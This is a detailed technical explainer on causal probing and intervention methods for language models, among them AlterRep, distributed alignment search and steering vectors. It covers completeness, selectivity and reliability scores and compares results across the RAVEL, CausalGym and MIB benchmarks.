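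Other researchers have tried to erase nonlinear information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) moves a representation along the gradient of a neural network probe until the probe assigns the two values equal probability, so it is in effect a GBI for concept removal. With a linear probe, one step of the right size is the same as INLP's projection, so in the running example it also gives (0.086, 0.057, 0.229). *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies LEACE, then learns a projection that makes the full distributions of the classes match, not just their averages. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

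### AlterRep: reflecting the hidden state

AlterRep, the method behind the relative-clause experiments that Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2021, is a counterfactual version of INLP. It trains the same series of probes but flips the part of the hidden state that they use instead of deleting it. If h_w is the part of h along one probe's weight vector, the edit towards the positive value, here plural, is:

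h⁺ = h_N + α Σ s_w h_w

The sum runs over all the probes. The sign s_w is −1 if a probe's logit is negative and +1 otherwise, so AlterRep flips only the parts that point towards the wrong value. An edit towards singular uses the opposite signs.

With one probe and α = 1, the running example becomes (−0.429, 0.314, 0.357), and its logit changes from −1.35 to +1.35. The new vector mirrors the old one across the probe's boundary. With α = 4, the setting that Ravfogel and colleagues used, the logit is 5.4 and the probability of "plural" is above 0.99.

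The size of the edit depends on how far the hidden state is from the boundary. With α = 1, a logit of −0.1 becomes only +0.1, while FGSM with a linear probe would move every hidden state by the same amount. The formula also has no intercept, so it reflects across the boundary only if the boundary passes through the origin. If the probe adds a large constant to its score, the reflection may not change the label.

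The other setting that controls the edit's strength is the number of probes. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight and found similar trends with other numbers. They note that 768 probes would cover BERT's entire hidden state, so the edit would no longer isolate anything.

A reflection can also change correlated properties. In the running example, it moves the logit for the number of "key" from −0.8 to +0.74, making both nouns plural, as FGSM did. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced this risk through their choice of training sentences. They put all the verbs in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the probes for relative clauses were unlikely to learn verb number. They also used the same words inside and outside relative clauses, which kept the probes from relying on particular words.

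This formula is a better basis for AlterRep code than the one in Canby and colleagues, which appears to contain an error. Their version adds multiples of the whole hidden state h instead of only its component along w. In the running example with α = 1, their formula for "plural" gives a logit of −1.82, which is further towards singular than the original logit. AlterRep did well in their tests, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

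### Interchange interventions: swapping in part of another run

An interchange intervention changes the property by copying in part of the model's hidden state for another sentence. The researcher chooses a base sentence, such as "the boy with the key ___ the door", and a source sentence, such as "the boys with the key ___ the door". They run the model on the source and save its hidden state at the gap. Then they run the model on the base, and at the same layer and position they replace part of the hidden state with the matching part of the saved one before the forward pass continues.

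If the source's hidden state in the running example were (−0.3, 0.4, 0.2), its logit would be 1.1. Swapping only the part along w would change the base's hidden state to about (−0.333, 0.267, 0.333), which also has a logit of 1.1. The edit has no strength setting like ε or α because the base gets as much "plural" as the source had. The researcher still has to choose how much of the hidden state to swap.

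The researcher then compares the result with a causal account of the task, which predicts the effect of changing only the subject's number. In this example, the model should switch from "locks" to "lock". Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of base and source pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

Early versions, including the one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), swapped whole neurons, which fails when each neuron carries a mixture of properties. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron depends on both inputs. The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the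 result is positive.

With a base input of (0, 1) and a source input of (1, 1), replacing the base's first value with the source's should change the answer to "true". But swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false". If the researcher rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the result is 0.08 and the answer is "true".

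Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this rotation:

1. Choose a layer, a position and the number of rotated coordinates to swap.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and label each pair with the answer the causal account predicts after the swap.
3. Rotate both hidden states, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back and complete the forward pass.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the model's output moves closer to the predicted answer, and repeat.

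The model's weights stay fixed throughout. DAS uses gradients to learn the subspace, but it isn't a GBI as defined here, because it has no probe and its edit is a swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition of DAS from rotations to any reversible transformation.

DAS requires more of its data than the probe-based methods do. A probe needs only sentences labeled for the target property. Canby and colleagues describe interchange methods as requiring minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in that property. The formal definition is less strict, but every pair still needs a predicted answer, so the researcher must already have a causal account of the task. The advantage is that the swapped values come from a real input, though the model may never produce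 the resulting combination of base and source values.

DAS trains the rotation to change the model's answers, so its success on the training pairs is weak evidence that it found the intended property. Geiger and colleagues report perfect interchange accuracy on BERT when they swapped 256 dimensions that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this was the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. When they examined the subspace, they found that it could be split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words. BERT had stored which words were in the sentences rather than the relation between them. They could not have learned this from the accuracy score alone, and in very large untrained networks DAS could even raise the score by exploiting random structure.

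### Adding a steering vector

Steering is a simpler edit that adds the same vector v to every hidden state, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average hidden state for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones, which requires only labelled examples. In the two-coordinate example, v is (2, 0). Adding it to the singular states (2, 3) and (−4, −3) gives (4, 3) and (−2, −3), which are exactly the plural states. By contrast, reflecting (2, 3) across the boundary of the best probe gives (3, 2), which the probe classifies as plural but which no plural subject produces. Steering works well here because singular and plural states differ by a constant shift, which may not be true in a real model. The added vector is also the same whatever the property's current value, so steering pushes a state that is already plural further in the same direction. FGSM with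 a linear probe is also a kind of steering.

### Does it make sense to erase grammatical number?

A counterfactual edit that makes "boy" plural has a counterpart in English, the same sentence with "boys". Canby and colleagues object that concept removal has no such counterpart, because every English noun has grammatical number. Researchers therefore have no real hidden state to compare with the edited one and no real examples for training a validation probe. Canby and colleagues think this problem, more than any fault in INLP or RLACE, probably explains why removal methods scored worse in their tests.

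The objection seems too strong. The earlier example, "the sheep with the keys", would give a real hidden state for a subject whose number is undecided. Such sentences are rare, and a model may represent "singular or plural" differently from "neither". But researchers could use them to check how a validation probe responds when the number is unclear.

The main evidence for the objection is that AlterRep scored much better than INLP with the same probes. This could also happen if INLP missed some of the information about grammatical number. Suppose a validation probe's logit for "plural" is −5, with −4 from directions that INLP found and −1 from directions it missed. Erasing the first part leaves −1, a probability of 0.27, so the subject still looks singular. Reflecting it instead gives 4 − 1 = 3, a probability of 0.95, because the reflected part outweighs the part that INLP missed.

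Removing information from a representation can test whether the model relies on it, even if no sentence matches the edited representation. Elazar and colleagues compare removal to an ablation test, in which a researcher takes out a component and measures what stops working. The edited system doesn't have to resemble a naturally occurring one for this kind of test.

Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions, to check that the damage didn't come from the size of the edit alone. BERT normally predicted 57 percent of hidden words correctly. After INLP removed coarse part-of-speech information, accuracy fell to 33 percent, compared with 55 percent after random deletion. Removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by less than one point. BERT's predictions therefore seem to depend much more on part of speech at that layer than on phrase boundaries,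 even though a probe could predict both.

To erase the grammatical relations between words, INLP had to remove so many directions that accuracy fell to 4.7 percent. Deleting random directions, the same check as before, gave the same result, so the experiment provided no evidence that BERT needed those relations.

In a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether INLP had removed too much. They gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained the layers after the edit. With part-of-speech labels, accuracy rose to 66 percent, higher than before the edit, so the model could make up for what it had lost. With grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 20 percent, which suggests that INLP had destroyed much more than the target property.

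## Scoring an intervention with independent probes

Elazar and colleagues had to retrain part of the model to check whether an edit had destroyed too much information. Canby and colleagues score the edited hidden state directly, without retraining the model. They train two validation probes, one for the target property and one for a non-target property, and compare each probe's output before and after the edit. In the running example, the probe for the number of "boy" measures completeness and the probe for the number of "key" measures selectivity. The reliability score combines the two.

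The interventional probe can't do this job, because a GBI adjusts the hidden state precisely to change that probe's output.

### Three sets of data

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled sentences into three sets with no overlap. Canby and colleagues used 40 percent for interventional probes, 40 percent for validation probes and 20 percent for testing.
2. Train the interventional probe on the first set and build the intervention from it.
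3. Subsample the second set so that the target and non-target properties are independent, then train a validation probe for each property on unedited hidden states.
4. Apply the intervention to the hidden states of the test sentences.
5. Run both validation probes on the original and edited test states, and calculate the scores.

The subsampling in step 3 matters because probes learn to use any feature that helps predict the label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe gave some weight to other features even in a setup designed to make it learn only the intended one.

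In ordinary text, the grammatical number of the subject is correlated with that of the neighbouring noun. The test set that Canby and colleagues used has about 31,000 sentences in which both nouns are singular and 4,000 in which both are plural. Another 5,000 have a singular subject and a plural neighbour, like "the boy with the keys", and 10,000 have the reverse. The neighbour is plural in 14 percent of sentences with a singular subject and 29 percent of those with a plural one. A probe for the neighbour's number could rely on the subject's number, and its output would then change whenever an edit changed the subject's number, even if the neighbour's stayed the same. If the validation data had the same proportions, keeping only two fifths of the sentences with two plural nouns would make the neighbour plural in 14 percent of sentences, whether the subject was singular or plural.

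Validation probes never train on edited hidden states, because the model didn't either. A probe that did could learn to recover traces of the property that the frozen model cannot use. A validation probe should show which value the model encodes, even when that value is wrong. If the model encodes "boy" as plural, the ideal output is "plural". But the training labels come from the sentences, so the probe approximates this ideal only when the model usually encodes the property correctly.

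The validation probes also need to be accurate. A probe that ignored the hidden state and always gave the same output would make every edit look perfectly selective. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, called these classifiers "oracle probes" and reported 99.4 percent accuracy for the subject and 88.4 percent for the neighbouring noun. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that always answered "singular" for the neighbouring noun would score 81.5 percent on the test set. The later version, which covers more models, reports 94.4 percent.

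### From probe outputs to scores

A validation probe gives a probability to each value of its property. The scores compare two such distributions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no values in common. For a property with two values, it is the change in the probability of either value.

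Completeness measures how close the probe's output after the edit, P̂, is to P\*, the output a perfect edit would produce. For a counterfactual intervention, P\* gives the new value a probability of 1:

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P\*)

Suppose the edit is meant to make "boy" plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. The distance between the probe's output (0.1, 0.9) and the target (0, 1) is 0.1, so completeness is 0.9. Counterfactual completeness always equals the probability of the new value. If the property has more than two values, Canby and colleagues average the score over all the values it could change to.

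For concept removal, P\* gives all k values the same probability:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(P̂, P\*)

The extra factor makes the score range from 0 to 1, because a distribution can be at most 1 − 1/k from uniform. With two values, the factor is 2. If removal leaves the probe at (0.7, 0.3), the distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.2 and completeness is 0.6. Overshooting also lowers the score. An edit that flips the probe's output from 100% "singular" to 100% "plural" has removed nothing, so its completeness is 0.

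Missing part of the information lowers a removal method's completeness score more than a counterfactual method's. In the earlier example, INLP missed the directions carrying a fifth of the evidence for "singular". Erasing the rest of the evidence left the probability of "plural" at 0.27, for a completeness score of 0.54. Reflecting it instead gave a probability of 0.95 and a completeness score of 0.95.

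Selectivity compares the non-target probe's output before the edit, P, with its output afterwards, P̂:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P̂, P)/m, where m = max(1 − min P, max P)

The normaliser m is the largest distance the distribution could have moved, which it would reach if the edit put all the probability on the value that was originally least likely. The formula lists two candidates for m, but the first is never smaller than the second, so m is always one minus the smallest original probability. If the output for "key" moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), the distance is 0.3, m is 0.8, and selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625.

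This selectivity score measures changes in the probe's probabilities, so it can rank interventions differently from a count of flipped labels. A move from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55) flips the predicted label but scores 0.82, while a move from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40) keeps the label and scores 0.61. An intervention also lowers selectivity if it makes the probe more confident in the right answer.

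Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

With completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.625, reliability is about 0.74.

Canby and colleagues average completeness and selectivity over the test sentences, then combine the two averages. About 83 percent of the sentences have no neighbouring noun of the relevant kind, so selectivity depends on the remaining sentences, roughly 50,000 of 305,000. Khorasani and colleagues, who reuse the framework, label the sentences without such a noun "none" and include them in the score. The two papers' selectivity scores for this task therefore measure slightly different things.

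Selectivity can also hide damage because 81.5 percent of the neighbouring nouns are singular. If an edit made the hidden states encode every neighbouring noun as singular, those 81.5 percent would be unchanged. With a fully confident probe, the edit's selectivity would therefore be 0.815, even though the hidden states no longer distinguished singular neighbours from plural ones. Reporting selectivity separately for originally singular and originally plural neighbours would expose the problem.

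### Why removal aims for equal probabilities

Whether (0.5, 0.5) or (0.7, 0.3) is the right target for removal depends on whether anyone can train a classifier on the edited hidden states. (0.7, 0.3) might seem more natural because about 70 percent of the subjects in the test set are singular.

Someone who removes gender from a representation to protect privacy has to assume that an opponent will train a new classifier on the result. Even if the representation no longer contains any information about individuals' gender, that classifier can learn the overall proportions and predict them for everyone. The edit succeeds if no classifier does better, so the target is the label distribution. The guardedness condition in *LEACE* is based on the same idea. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) counts an erasure as successful when a particular family of classifiers can't recover the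 property.

In causal probing, neither the frozen model nor the validation probe can adapt to the edited hidden states. Canby and colleagues argue that if the edit has removed everything that favours one value over another, nothing is left to make "singular" more probable than "plural", so they use the uniform distribution as the target.

This argument works better for an ideal validation probe than for a real one. A probe trained on data with 70 percent singular subjects also learns that proportion, and without other evidence its output may return to about (0.7, 0.3). Perfect removal would then score only 0.6 for completeness. Training the validation probe on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects should prevent this, but making the two properties independent doesn't. The language model may have a similar bias, since it learned from text in which singular subjects are more common.

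### What the harmonic mean rewards

Because reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, it is lower when the two are unequal, even if their ordinary average is the same. An edit that scores 0.6 on both has a reliability of 0.6, while one that scores 0.9 and 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45, although both average 0.6. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1, so if its completeness is 0, its ordinary average is 0.5 but its reliability is 0. Canby and colleagues compare their score to the F1 score for classifiers, which combines precision and recall in the same way.

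Because the formula treats completeness and selectivity alike, an edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.625 has the same reliability, 0.74, as an edit with those scores swapped. The more complete edit is better for showing that a model doesn't use a property, because unchanged predictions are informative only if the edit changed the target. The more selective edit is better for showing that a model does use the property, because it causes less collateral damage that could explain a change in predictions. A paper should therefore report both scores alongside reliability.

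The score also depends on whether completeness and selectivity are averaged across edits before or after they are combined. Suppose half the edits change the target perfectly but ruin the non-target property, and the other half do nothing. Average completeness and average selectivity are both 0.5, so reliability is 0.5, even though none of the edits was useful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), a steering benchmark, combines the scores for each response before averaging. It takes the harmonic mean of three ratings: how well the response includes the intended concept, how relevant it is to the instruction, and how fluent it is. Combining the scores for each edit first in the example above would give 0.

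When there are several non-target properties, Canby and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the selectivity scores. If an edit leaves nine properties untouched and completely changes a tenth, its average selectivity is 0.9, and with completeness of 0.9, its reliability is also 0.9. But the edit could be useless if the tenth property affects the model's answer. The paper's experiments have only one non-target property, so this problem doesn't arise there, but anyone extending the method to several should report the lowest selectivity as well as the average.

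In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 ways of controlling a model's output, including steering, prompting and fine-tuning. They averaged eleven side effects, such as lost knowledge and changes in social bias, into one score, but the ranking of methods changed from one side effect to another.

### Choosing the strength of an edit

Canby and colleagues use the validation probes to choose each intervention's strength setting, such as ε for a GBI or α for AlterRep. They apply the intervention at many strengths, plot completeness against selectivity, and pick the setting with the highest reliability. They repeat the search for each method and layer.

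The three-number example from earlier shows how this works. The hidden state is still (0.6, −0.2, 0.1), and FGSM still uses the interventional probe with weights (−2, 1, 0.5). Suppose a separately trained validation probe for the number of "boy" has weights (−3, 2, 1), and the validation probe for "key" has the weights used before, (−1, 1, 0). Increasing ε gives these results:

| ε | Completeness (probability that "boy" is plural) | Probability that "key" is plural | Selectivity | Reliability |
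|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Of these settings, 0.5 has the highest reliability. The edits at 0.25 and 1 both have a reliability of 0.50, but the edit at 0.25 barely changes "boy", while the edit at 1 also makes "key" plural. A researcher who tried only those two values would underrate the method, so the search needs closely spaced settings.

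Another approach is to fix a completeness level in advance, such as 0.9, and use the weakest edit that reaches it. In the table, this gives an ε of 0.75, with selectivity of 0.48. This rule suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model ignores a property. If the predictions stayed the same at an ε of 0.5, the edit might have been too weak, since the validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.29. A fixed level also makes methods easier to compare, because they then differ only in how much damage they do. But the level is arbitrary, and a method that never reaches it gets no score.

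Showing the whole curve avoids choosing a rule. For steering, Yang and colleagues plot how strongly the output expresses a concept against the average side effect at each steering strength. Some steering methods had beaten a prompting baseline on earlier benchmarks, but on these plots none of them expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also causing more side effects.

Whichever rule a researcher uses to select the strength, the final score should come from sentences that weren't used in the selection. The best of many settings usually leads partly by chance, and that part of its lead disappears on new sentences. Khorasani and colleagues tune on the interventional data and use the test data only for reporting. Wu and colleagues have just ten instructions per concept, so they choose the strength on five and report the score on the other five. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tunes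 the strength separately for each feature it steers, which creates more opportunities to benefit from chance. Yang and colleagues choose one strength per method on the same prompts they use for evaluation, and acknowledge that this may make the results look somewhat better.

Canby and colleagues describe no separate tuning set, so they appear to have computed their best scores on the same sentences they used to choose the settings. This should make little difference with so many sentences. If selectivity had a standard deviation of 0.3 across sentences, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.001 with 50,000 sentences and 0.13 with five.

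### Selectivity of a probe and selectivity of an edit

In older research on probing, "selectivity" describes a probe, not an edit. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know whether a probe's accuracy reflected the hidden states or the probe's own ability to memorise. They built control tasks by giving each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "boy" might always be a 7. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

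They tested this on parts of speech, using hidden states from an older language model called ELMo. A neural network probe was right 97.3 percent of the time on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task but only 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. Shrinking the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points, with real-task accuracy of 97.2 percent.

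Barez and colleagues still use this definition in their 2026 survey, so readers will meet both meanings. Hewitt and Liang's score involves no edit and can be negative, as it was for one of their probes on a parsing task. Canby and colleagues take their definition from Elazar and colleagues, who ask whether an edit affected only the intended property and warn readers not to confuse the two meanings.

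Elazar and colleagues measured selectivity differently, by restoring the erased labels and checking whether the model recovered. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated that test on BERT, which originally predicted visible words with 94 percent accuracy. After they erased grammatical relations and restored the labels, accuracy reached 87 percent with INLP and 97 percent with LEACE. Compared with LEACE, INLP had evidently removed more information that the labels couldn't replace. These percentages come from a partly retrained model, so they aren't comparable with selectivity scores from validation probes.

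The two meanings also lead to different advice about which probe to use. Hewitt and Liang's results favour linear probes or very small networks. Canby and colleagues use larger networks as validation probes in their main results, because a weak probe could miss information that remains after an edit. They cite *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) to support using more powerful probes. That paper also criticises control tasks as unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it must have the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

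Memorisation could still distort a completeness score. Suppose a validation probe learned to recognise the word "boy" and label it singular. If an edit changed the number information that the model uses to choose a verb but left the word's identity intact, the probe would still output "singular", and completeness would be too low. Linear probes have less capacity to memorise, so repeating the tests with them is a useful check. When Canby and colleagues did this on BERT and Pythia-160M, another small language model, the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

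## Scoring an intervention by the model's behaviour

Behavioural scores measure how the rest of the model responds to an edited hidden state, whereas validation probes measure only the edit's effect on that state. A researcher writes a causal account of how the model does a task, edits the hidden state, and checks whether the output matches the account's prediction. If its predictions hold under many edits, the account is faithful to the model.

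A low score may mean either that the edit failed or that the account of how the model works is wrong. A high score can also mislead, since some edits produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### Agreement with a causal account

The most common behavioural score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base and source pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer after the swap. To predict the answer, the researcher sets one variable in the causal account to its value for the source, then works out the answer for the base. *Causal Abstraction* develops the theory behind the score.

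*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives an example from addition. In this account, the model adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, then adds the tens digits and the carry. The base input is 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 makes 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The source input is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If the source's carry replaces the base's, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the account predicts 32.

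If the edited model outputs 32, the pair counts as a success. An output of 42 would suggest that the edit did nothing, and an output of 77 would suggest that it copied the source's whole answer. If the model matches the account on three pairs out of four, IIA is 75 percent.

An edit is unlikely to produce a specific prediction like 32 by accident, but some pairs are easier to get right. Half of the benchmark's pairs for this task are random, and in about half of those the carry is the same for both inputs, so the answer shouldn't change. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 25 percent. Replacing the whole hidden state can also score well, even though it has no selectivity. On multiple-choice questions, it transferred the answer letter correctly 100 percent of the time at the best layer of Llama 3.1.

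Mueller and colleagues also discard inputs that the unedited model gets wrong, so their scores reflect only how the model produces correct answers.

### Edits that match no real input

A GBI has no source input to copy from. Davies and colleagues therefore adapted IIA into a competence score:

C = average over x and z of S(M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)))

Here M(x | do(z)) is the model's output for input x after an edit sets the properties to the values z. G is the causal account's output under the same change, and S measures how similar the two outputs are, from 0 to 1. The values in z can form a combination that never occurs in the data, which lets a researcher simulate unfamiliar conditions. But as Davies and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no hidden state that represents such a combination.

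Their experiments use 14 relations between words, such as "is a" and "is part of", with a set of fill-in-the-blank prompts for each. For every prompt, they switch off each relation in turn and compare the model's top k predictions before and after. Switching off the relation the task depends on should replace all k predictions, while switching off any of the other 13 should replace none.

For the prompt "orangutans are ___" with k = 2, switching off "is a" scores 0.5 if it replaces one of the top two predictions, and switching off "is part of" scores 1 if it leaves both in place. The final score is the average over all 14 edits, all prompts and every k from 1 to 10.

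Davies and colleagues compare their results with a model whose predictions all change after every edit, which would score 1/14, or about 0.07. If no edit changed any prediction, the score would be 13/14, or about 0.93. This is more worrying, because edits that are too weak can make almost any model look highly competent. Reporting the score for the relevant relation separately from the other 13 would expose this problem. The score also doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct, so a model could be wrong on every prompt and still score 1.

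### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, measure the intended and unintended effects separately. Their benchmark covers facts about five kinds of thing, including cities, whose attributes include country, continent and language. A method has to find the part of the hidden state for "Paris" that holds its continent. The researcher replaces that part with the matching part from a sentence about Tokyo, then runs two tests:

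- **Cause:** the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" should now produce "Asia".
- **Iso** (for isolation): the prompt "People in Paris speak" should still produce "French".

Cause is the rough behavioural counterpart of completeness, and Iso of selectivity. A validation probe can show that an edit was complete even if the model doesn't use the property, whereas a high Cause score also requires the model to use it. Iso doesn't detect damage that is too small to change the model's answer, or damage to attributes that no prompt tests.

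RAVEL's overall score, Disentangle, is the ordinary average of the two. An edit that does nothing scores about 50 percent under this average, unlike under the harmonic mean used for reliability.

The two scores also trade off, as completeness and selectivity do. When methods swapped more dimensions, Cause generally rose and Iso fell. Some attributes were especially hard to separate. All five supervised methods struggled to change a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude. This difficulty may come more from the model than from the methods.

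### Measuring effects on minimal pairs

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, 28 of them adapted from an earlier collection, SyntaxGym. Each test uses a minimal pair, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". The next word should be "is" after the first and "are" after the second. Because "senators" stays the same, it can't explain the difference.

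Each method supplies one direction in the hidden state. The researcher swaps the part along that direction from one sentence into the other, and measures how far the model's preference moves:

effect = log[ (p(is) / p(are)) × (p′(are) / p′(is)) ]

Here p is the probability before the edit and p′ the probability after it. Suppose the model first gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, a ratio of 8 to 1. After the edit, it gives "is" 0.2 and "are" 0.4, a ratio of 1 to 2. The effect is log(8 × 2), or 2.77 with natural logarithms. An effect of zero means the edit did not change the ratio.

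This measure detects changes that IIA would miss, but it can be large even when the answer stays the same. If the odds of "is" over "are" fell from 1,000:1 to 10:1, the effect would be 4.6 and the model would still output "is". The formula also includes only these two words. If the edit left "is" with a probability of 0.0002 and "are" with 0.0004, the effect would again be 2.77, although the model would now almost always output something else.

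### Which methods lead

The table compares scores from the three benchmarks. The RAVEL column gives Disentangle scores for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on entities that were not in the methods' training data. The CausalGym columns give the average effect on Pythia-6.9B before and after a correction explained below. The MIB columns give IIA for a city's country and for the carry in addition, averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). The last row is calculated from the design of each test.

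| Method | RAVEL (%) | CausalGym, effect | CausalGym, corrected | MIB, country (%) | MIB, carry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 9.95 | 2.48 | 58 | 54 |
| Learned choice of coordinates | 52.2 | – | – | 53 | 47 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 3.42 | 3.79 | – | – |
| Difference in means | – | 2.91 | 2.85 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | – | – | 50 | 38 |
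| Principal components | 39.5 | 1.81 | 1.50 | 48 | 37 |
| Whole hidden state | 40.5 | – | – | 47 | 35 |
| Edit that does nothing | about 50 | 0 | 0 | about 50 | about 25 |

DAS has the highest uncorrected score in every column. A version that Huang and colleagues trained on both Cause and Iso scored higher on RAVEL, with 60.1 percent on new entities and 65.6 percent on new prompts. Even these scores are not far above the 50 percent for making no intervention, and several methods fell below 50 percent. The carry results are also weak, with DAS reaching only 31 percent on the smaller Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not represent a carry at all.

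Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are popular, but on MIB they worked no better than the hidden state's ordinary coordinates. An SAE learns, without labels, to rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, and then to rebuild the hidden state from that list. SAEs may have done poorly in RAVEL partly because the rebuilt hidden state is never quite the same as the original, which can change the model's behaviour before anyone edits a feature. Running the model on the rebuilt but unedited hidden state shows how much of the change in behaviour comes from the rebuilding.

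Mueller and colleagues note that SAEs also performed worse than simple steering methods on AxBench. The other three benchmarks score only the next word or a short answer, so they can't detect an edit that ruins longer text. AxBench can, because its score includes fluency, so an edit that forces a concept into incoherent sentences scores poorly.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used MIB. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised the average score for a city's country on Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70 percent. One of the team's two variants also raised the score for the position of a multiple-choice answer from 77 to 81 percent, but the other scored 53 percent on the carry, no better than ordinary DAS.

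None of these comparisons includes a GBI, although researchers have since run GBIs on CausalGym's tasks.

### Why a large effect is weak evidence

DAS has an advantage in these tests because it trains on the model's answers. To measure how much of its success came from that training, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct words with arbitrary ones, so a method had to make the model say "dog" where it would normally say "he", and "give" where it would say "she". No grammatical mechanism connects these words to gender, so a method that succeeds must be creating the connection. They then subtracted each method's effect on the arbitrary words from its effect on the real ones.

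They call the result "selectivity", after Hewitt and Liang's measure for probes, so the word has yet another meaning here. On Pythia-6.9B, DAS lost three quarters of its score and fell behind both the linear probe and the difference in means. The linear probe scored highest on every Pythia model they tested with at least 160 million parameters. DAS also found effects in an untrained model.

DAS can only rotate the hidden state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the method can use any reversible transformation instead, then under fairly weak assumptions a suitable one can match any neural network to any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states, and that the hidden states at a layer can lead to every possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough transformation can identify the input, compute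 what the algorithm would do, and build a hidden state that produces the required answer. The transformation then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

Their experiments support this. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Nonlinear transformations reached 100 percent IIA on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Restricting the method to linear transformations avoids the problem identified in the proof, but assumes that the model encodes information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the transformations should be allowed to be. Arad and colleagues raise the same concern about the nonlinear variants in their competition, and ask for more controls before anyone treats the learned variables as ones the model itself uses.

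Methods fitted without using the model's answers are less exposed to this problem. A GBI follows a probe trained only to label hidden states, not to find edits that produce "are". If its edits change the verb as predicted, that is more independent evidence than the same result from DAS. This advantage shrinks if the researcher chooses ε, the layer or the probe to maximize the effect on the output.

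### Steering a model is different from finding what it uses

Changing a representation can change a model's output even if that representation plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but a value above 0.5 would make the model produce a plural verb. The model normally gets the subject's number from another token.

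Suppose a singular sentence has the hidden state (−1, 0) and a plural one has (1, 0). A researcher replaces the singular state's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the plural state's. The singular state becomes (0, 1), and the model switches to a plural verb. The pair counts towards IIA because both inputs were real and the model gives the answer the causal account predicts. Yet the edit worked through the second coordinate, which is always 0 in normal use, and deleting both coordinates would not have changed the model's choice of verb.

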